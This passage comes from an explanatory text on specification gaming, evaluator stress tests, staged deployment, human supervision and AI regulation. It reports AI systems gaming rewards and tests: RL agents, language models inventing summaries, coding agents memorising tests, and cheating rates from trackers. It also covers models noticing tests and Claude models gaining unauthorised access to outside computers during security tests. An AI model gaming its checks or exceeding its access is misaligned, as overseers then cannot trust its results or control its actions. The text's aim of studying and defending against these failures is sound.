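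The method depends on weak agents failing in ways related to the finished agent's failures, as the researchers acknowledge. That assumption is reasonable for falling over, but less likely to hold for failures that appear only once an agent becomes skilled, such as box surfing or the larger traffic networks stopping cars on the ramp. The search also covers only situations that the designers' generator can produce, so it would never have moved the coin in CoinRun. Finally, it needs an automatic way to recognise failure, and a search for low game scores would not have found the boat's high-scoring behaviour in the lagoon.

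### Testing the evaluator

In specification gaming, the measure is at fault, so testers can examine it directly. An evaluator stress test changes an output in ways that should not affect its quality, such as by reformatting it, and checks whether the score changes. If it does, a system could learn to raise its score without doing the task better. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) proposes using such tests on reinforcement learning agents and language models.

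For reinforcement learning, the reported precision is 78.4% and the reported recall is 81.7%, so about 22% of the alarms were false and about 18% of the gaming went undetected. But the paper's first version, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, gives the same figures for a different method, a set of six automatic detectors. The figures are therefore weak evidence for the evaluator stress test until someone repeats the experiment.

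The first version describes how the six detectors work. One compares the reward with the agent's true performance, another looks for unusual sequences of actions, and a third looks for scores far outside the normal range. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes to provide reference answers. The first of these detectors needs a measure of true performance, which designers often lack. A designer who had one could train the agent on it instead, unless it was too expensive to collect for every episode.

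As with the sepsis alerts, the detectors' precision would fall where gaming is rarer. If 20% of the labelled episodes involved gaming (an invented figure) but only 2% did in ordinary use, precision would drop from 78% to about 23%.

### The tank detector that recognised the weather

In a well-known story about shortcuts, the US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network does perfectly until someone tries it on new photographs, where it does no better than chance. The original photographs with tanks were from cloudy days and those without were from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

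The writer Gwern Branwen collected dozens of versions of the story for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no original source. The versions contradict each other. In some, the tanks were photographed on sunny days, and in others the network relied on the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed. The story is set anywhere from the early years of neural networks to the 1991 Gulf War.

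Versions of the story contradict each other about which test would have caught the problem, so it can't settle that question. In some versions, the network fails the first time anyone shows it photographs from outside the training set, so an ordinary held-out test would have been enough. In others, it passes a held-out test and fails only on photographs that the Pentagon takes later, so the army needed separately collected data.

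The tank story may be based on a real project. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs for the army. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. Neither his recollection nor the published paper mentions a failure, and the team's method of preparing the photographs removed differences in overall brightness. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, says in an email quoted in the online discussion *machine learning and unintended consequences* that the story comes from a remark he made at a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier. After the speaker showed a network that detected tanks, Fredkin suggested from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen concludes that people probably began to retell this suggestion as something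 that had happened.

As people retold the tank story, they also dropped their doubts about it. Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* quotes a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus that introduces the story as a legend. According to Branwen, a book that Hubert Dreyfus published the same year tells it in nearly the same words but leaves out "legend". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, now lists the story as Incident 293, "Image Classification of Battle Tanks", and attaches Branwen's article.

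Something similar happened with a classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by detecting snow. Its designers deliberately trained it badly to find out whether people would notice the problem when shown an explanation of its predictions. A 2017 article retold this as an accident, but in this case anyone can check the original paper, where the researchers state that they did it intentionally.

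First-hand accounts are better evidence because the people who built a system know what they intended and what they changed. But they can misremember, and Fredkin was describing events decades earlier. An account is most reliable when it comes with code, recordings or a report from the time. For NetHack, the competition organisers' report showed that people had done at least some of the gaming that a later account attributed to the agents.

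### What collections of failures can show

Victoria Krakovna merged several lists of such cases into one in 2018 and invited readers to send in more, as she explains in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Her list is for clear cases of gaming, not merely poor solutions. Dharna and colleagues published 26 accounts in August 2026, covering the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen were new accounts from the scientists involved, and the rest came from papers, interviews and other public descriptions. The collection concentrates on surprises that researchers met while working on something else, and mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a system will misbehave.

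These collections are good evidence that such failures happen with many kinds of algorithm and to careful people. Testers can also use them to check a new system for exploits that others have already seen. But Dharna and colleagues also claim that their accounts show unexpected behaviour to be commonplace in modern AI. Twenty-six cases can't show this without a count of the projects in which nothing surprising happened, because the cases could come from a hundred projects or a hundred thousand.

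Selection also affects which failures people hear about. A boat on fire makes a good story, and its designers lose nothing by telling it. A company that finds a flaw in a product it sells has reasons to keep quiet. Nobody can report a failure they haven't noticed. Published accounts therefore probably include too many visible, harmless failures in games and too few hidden ones in commercial systems. The cases in the table have the same bias, so we can't use them to estimate what share of failures people find before release.

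To estimate a failure rate, researchers have to choose the systems before they know the results. Shihab and colleagues partly met this condition by examining 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments, but they had built three of the environments to provoke gaming. They also relied on agreement between their own detectors for the episodes without expert labels, which they acknowledge is circular. The reviews of X-ray and other imaging models are more useful because they count successes as well as failures, though they cover only models that someone chose to test elsewhere and whose results a journal published.

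## Arguments for stress testing, human oversight and staged deployment

Nobody knows how often learned systems fail in these ways, but designers still have to decide how much to test before release. The usual case for stress tests and gradual release has three premises: designers can't foresee every exploit, average scores hide failures, and harm grows with exposure. If these are true, designers should search for failures deliberately, and do so while few people depend on the system.

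There is good support for the claim that designers struggle to foresee specific exploits. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that earned reward for making items in the video game Minecraft. It learned to click on an item in the recipe book and close its inventory before the game had filled the crafting grid. The item then appeared in the inventory, and the agent got the reward without making anything. Few designers would have thought of that sequence of clicks, but designers can often anticipate the type of exploit. Someone who knew about the program that deleted its answer files might have checked whether the agent could get the reward without making the item.

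Rostamzadeh and colleagues warn that a system with 99% accuracy may have severe faults hidden in the other 1%. For example, a model that makes 100 mistakes on 10,000 patients is 99% accurate, but if all the mistakes are among the 200 patients with a rare condition, it is wrong about half of those patients. Scoring the model separately on those 200, which D'Amour and colleagues count as a stress test, would reveal the problem.

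If failures are independent, their number grows roughly in proportion to use. A fault that occurs in 1 of 10,000 uses causes about 1,000 failures in ten million. Harm can grow faster than use, as with the German petrol stations, where margins rose only once every station in a small area had adopted pricing software. Staged deployment relies on people reporting early failures and designers fixing them, so that harm grows more slowly than use.

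The argument also needs a fourth premise, that testing prevents enough harm to justify the effort. The other three premises hold for the boat in CoastRunners, but it did not need a staged release because too little harm was at stake.

### From small systems to language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from systems that couldn't represent what their designers wanted. Language models can to some extent, so they might game their objectives less. Greater competence can also remove the incentive to take a shortcut. The Minecraft agent's trick produced items that it couldn't use to make better ones. Dharna and colleagues report that once an agent had learned to craft properly and earn the larger rewards that followed, the trick lowered its total score. But a more capable system also searches better, takes on longer tasks and can do more damage when it games its objective.

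In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on small grid worlds designed for simpler agents. In one, a boat is supposed to follow arrows around a circuit. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, ended up stepping on and off a single arrow, much like the boat in the lagoon, while a version of the Chinese model Qwen that reasons before acting completed laps. The prompts gave neither model a goal. However, GPT-5-mini also earned less of the visible reward than Qwen (9.4 against 24.1), so its behaviour was at least partly incompetence. The same Qwen model scored well on a test of whether agents resist being switched off, but only because it mistook the off switch for an item to collect.

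Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. The visible reward rose, but the hidden score, which measured how well the models did what the designers wanted, did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were competent enough to find a fairly rewarding strategy early, and they stopped exploring before they found a safe one.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight more realistic tasks. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the program that checks the work looks only at its format. Some models invented a summary. Every model tested gamed the specification in most of the tasks at least some of the time. The paper also compares four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning to improve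 reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. Part of this increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes got stuck before they could cheat.

Coding agents give the clearest evidence that greater capability can either reduce or increase unintended behaviour. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that combined features. For a database, a visible test might sort records and a hidden one might join, group and filter them in a single query. Nearly all the agents' programs passed the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden scores, but the gap grew with the length of the task. The worst gap was 21 percentage points on tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks that needed more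 than 25,000.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad because an honest programmer who failed to make the features work together would produce the same gap. But some cases were plain cheating, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

The newest figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports cheating rates across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These differences are too large for cheating to be a fixed consequence of capability, and they suggest that developers can reduce it substantially.

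The rates depend heavily on the test, though. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 had a rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, and was still the most honest model. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's argument that the target should be very close to zero because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. At a rate of 0.8%, a thousand agents with 50 opportunities each per day would cheat about 400 times a day.

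Models that learn to cheat on minor tasks may also cheat on serious ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that researchers trained a model to game tasks where this did little harm. Its rate of successful gaming on tasks with serious consequences rose from 28% to 78%, and the effect was greater in the larger of two models. The tasks were artificial and resembled each other, so the effect in ordinary training could be much smaller. Cheating could also become more harmful without becoming more frequent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect and more damaging, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

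The evidence shows no single trend. The best current models rarely game their tasks, but models sometimes do so even when they understand what people want, so the case for testing applies to large systems as well as small ones.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system passes n tests without failing. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, set this chance to 5%:

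(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

By the rule of three, if a system passes 300 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100 uses. Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced, and medical journals have discussed it since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule gives an upper limit rather than an estimate, so even a side effect that the drug never causes gets a limit of 3/n, where n is the number of people in the trial.

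Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to automated cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a company would need

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. If some deaths occurred and the company wanted to estimate the rate to within 20%, it would need about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same cars.

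Injury rates are easier to test than death rates because injuries are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a system would need about 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it does no worse. Test driving before release can therefore provide some evidence about injuries, but almost none about deaths. By February 2026, after years of carrying passengers, Waymo had driven 200 million driverless miles, still short of the 275 million needed for deaths. A company that completed California's minimum of 50,000 test miles without a crash could rule out only rates above one crash in about 17,000 miles, whereas human drivers have a reported crash about every 526,000 miles.

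A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that this calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Developers already have evidence from design reviews, simulation and track tests before they put a car on the road, and the miles only need to add to that evidence. The objection is fair, and Kalra and Paddock also conclude that companies need methods other than driving. But the calculation still shows that a few million miles without a death do not prove a car is safe.

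### Why a pilot finds what tests miss

The same formula shows how likely testers are to see a fault at all. The chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault that affects 1 use in 10,000:

| Uses | Chance of seeing the fault | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tests | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 30,000-use pilot | 95% | 3 |
| 10 million (full release) | Practically 100% | 1,000 |

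A designer who runs 1,000 random tests will probably see no failures and release the system. A pilot with 30,000 uses will almost certainly reveal the fault, with about three failures instead of the 1,000 expected after a full release. If the fault occurs only under a particular condition, such as a dark rug, a stress test can reveal it in one attempt without harming anybody. This works only if the tester thinks of dark rugs, so the pilot is there to find faults under conditions that nobody thought of.

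The length of a pilot depends on how often people use the system. A pilot of 30,000 uses would take two days at an online service with 15,000 uses a day, but more than eight years at a clinic with ten uses a day. Small organisations therefore have to pool their results or rely on more targeted tests.

### Silent running, rollback and stopping rules

Silent running is the safest way to use live data. The system receives the same information as it would in service, but nobody acts on its output. Hospitals that ran the sepsis alert this way could count its false alarms before any nurse had to answer one. Silent running also exposes practical faults that tidy old records may hide, such as test results that arrive too late.

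Running a system silently can't show how people will respond to its output. It is also less informative for systems whose actions change what happens next. If an automated car's software, running silently, would have turned left while the human driver went straight on, the recording doesn't show what the car would have met on the left.

In a pilot, a small group of people act on the system's output. The choice of group matters because a pilot at the most enthusiastic hospital provides little evidence about how the system would work at others. If the designers choose users at random and keep a comparison group, they can also tell whether a change in results came from the system or from something else that happened at the same time.

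A pilot is much safer if its managers can roll the system back to the earlier version or way of working. Someone has to keep the old version ready and have the authority to switch to it, and the staff must still know how to work without the new system. A hospital that has dismissed the nurses who used to screen patients can switch off its new program but can't return to the old arrangement. Rollback is harder still for systems that learn from one another. A seller can restore last month's pricing table, but its rival's program will have changed since then.

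A stopping rule states in advance which results will end the pilot. Without one, people who have invested in the system will be tempted to explain each failure away. Suppose the designers can accept one minor failure in 10,000 uses, and they decide to stop a 30,000-use pilot at the eighth failure. If the true rate is one in 10,000, they should expect three failures, and the chance of reaching eight is only about 1%. If the true rate is five times that, they should expect 15, and the rule will stop the pilot about 98% of the time, on average after about 16,000 uses. If a failure could kill someone, it is usually sensible to stop at the first one.

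### When staging works

Releasing a system gradually helps only if people notice its failures, can trace them to the system, and can reverse or at least contain the damage. A shop's recommendation program that suggests winter coats in July meets all three conditions, but several of the systems discussed earlier did not.

Nobody would have noticed the fault in the care-management score during a pilot, however large, because the overlooked patients were never offered extra help. To find the fault, the designers would have needed to compare scores with health records, as the later audit did.

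The harm from higher petrol prices would have been hard to trace. A pilot at one station would probably have looked harmless, because the increase depended on its rivals adopting the software too. Even a pilot at every local station would have had to run for more than a year to reveal the increase.

Automated cars can injure people, and a later software update cannot undo the injury. The early stages of deploying such systems therefore need extra protection, such as low speeds and a second employee in the car, and the company has to do more of its testing where nobody can get hurt.

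### Human supervisors

Designers often rely on a person to catch whatever the tests missed. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, give two reasons to doubt that this works well. One is automation bias, in which clinicians accept a program's advice and stop looking for evidence against it. The effect is reportedly strongest when the program calls a case normal, which is when an illness is easiest to miss. The other is automation complacency. People are least likely to catch a program's errors if it has generally been reliable, if they are doing several things at once, and if they are near the end of a shift.

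A more reliable system can make its supervisor less effective. Suppose a program makes an error in 1 of 100 cases and an alert supervisor catches 90% of them. One error in 1,000 cases gets through. The designers improve the program until it errs in 1 of 500 cases, but the supervisor, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches just 40%. Now 1.2 errors in 1,000 cases get through, slightly more than before. These numbers are invented, and Challen and colleagues don't estimate how large the effect is in practice.

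The cases in earlier sections mostly support this concern. Uber's operator was watching a television show, Waymo's remote assistant gave the car the wrong answer about a school bus, and doctors did little to correct the care-management score. But people also found the asthma rule, the boat's lagoon and the reversed X-ray images. They were looking for faults, and they had time to think and information the system lacked. A supervisor who has only seconds to spot one error in a long run of correct outputs has a much harder task.

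Some changes make supervision easier. Challen and colleagues recommend that a program withhold a prediction when it has low confidence or too little information, so that the clinician knows when to take over. Managers can also measure supervisors' attention by planting known errors, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. Unlike telling supervisors to stay alert, this lets managers estimate how many real errors are getting through.

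Large systems produce too much output for people to check all of it. Zhao and colleagues point out that coding agents write more than any developer can review, so automatic tests become the only real supervision. Other programs can do some of the checking. The UK's AISI used a language model to search its test records for cheating, and it treats the rates it found as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

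### Cost and false assurance

Testing takes money and time, and people who would have benefited from the system have to wait. This delay was a serious objection to testing automated cars, and it applies equally to a medical program that works. The best reply is to match the amount of testing to the possible harm. A film recommender needs little more than a quick trial and a way to switch it off. A program that decides who receives intensive care should first run for months without affecting anyone's treatment. During those months, patients miss only a benefit that nobody has yet demonstrated.

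A more troubling objection is that a passed test may make people less careful than no test would. When a study reports no harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The rule of three covers only the second question. If a monitor catches a share d of failures and detects none in n uses, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/(d × n). Missing half the failures therefore doubles the limit, and a monitor that can't recognise a certain type of failure provides no limit on the rate of that type.

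The rule also holds only if the tests resemble real use and the system stays the same. Ten thousand trips without a failure in dry weather are little evidence of how the system will perform in snow. A software update weakens the evidence from earlier versions, though rerunning the old tests can restore some of it. Designers can make false confidence less likely by reporting the limit together with its conditions, for example "fewer than 1 failure in 3,000 trips, in dry weather, with last month's version".

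### Tests that become targets

Goodhart's law also applies to safety tests when designers use the results to train or select systems. Dharna and colleagues describe an example in a tool that searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. A second model judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The search found strange prompts that led the judge to label safe answers as unsafe, and filled its collection with them. The researchers got better results when they asked the judge to compare two answers instead of scoring one.

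Evaluators now have to look for loopholes in their own tests. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that models may have learned to exploit such loopholes during training, and in a review of old test records it found agents that had solved tasks with information they were not supposed to have. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In another of Dharna's accounts, Anthropic researchers hid a sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated documents and asked the model Claude 3 Opus to find it. The model found the sentence and added that someone had perhaps inserted it to test the model's attention. A model that can tell tests from ordinary use might behave well only in tests, so its good results would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

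SpecBench shows that hidden tests help, but they become less useful over time because each time designers fix a fault that a test revealed, they fit the system to that test a little more. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends that a separate team specify and collect the test data, which makes designers and testers less likely to overlook the same things. Public rankings are especially vulnerable to systems being fitted to the test. Gray Swan's chief scientist hopes that its tracker will start a "race to the top", but companies that compete on 25 known scenarios could improve on those more than on others, so Gray Swan would need to keep replacing them.

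### Conditions that no test foresees

The National Academies report acknowledges that no team can anticipate every condition a system will face. Engineers can build a detector that warns when the system meets something new, then test it on unfamiliar objects they have kept back. But nobody can check before deployment whether those objects resemble the new things the system will meet in use.

This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, and it makes careful deployment more important. The report recommends that a system act cautiously when it is uncertain. A car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down, which is safer and gives its cameras a better view. The developers should then collect examples of whatever was new, retrain the system and test it again. New vehicles and new diseases keep appearing, so this work continues for as long as the system is in use.

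### Harm done by testing

Tests can hurt people too, as Uber's crash in Tempe showed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents of a different kind, in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. They were also running without the safeguards that released models have, which is normal in such tests because evaluators want to know what a model can do.

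Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The tests therefore exposed a real fault, but they also harmed outsiders who had not agreed to take part. The company's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 records and missed a group of tests that also had internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident. A later search of 481 million records, which would take one person about 900 years to read at one record a minute, found no others of similar severity.

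These incidents are a reason to run the tests themselves in stages. Anthropic paused its security tests and later resumed them under stricter rules, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Outside testers must now use isolated systems with no internet access. They must first look for weaknesses in the test environment under close supervision, and they must monitor the tests continuously. Abandoning the tests would not have removed the fault, and customers might have discovered it next.

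### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act contains most of these ideas. Developers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants, must test them before release against measures and thresholds set in advance. They must design each system so that people can supervise and stop it, and make supervisors aware of automation bias. They must also monitor the system after release. But few developers have to comply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

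Under American law, a manufacturer normally needs new clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration for a change to medical software that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. This suits planned retraining on new data, but a change that the plan doesn't cover still needs a new review.

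The main American ideas for the most capable general models are still proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would add a stage inside the company, before any customer has access. By the arithmetic above, its value would depend less on its length than on how many trials evaluators could run and how many failures they could recognise.
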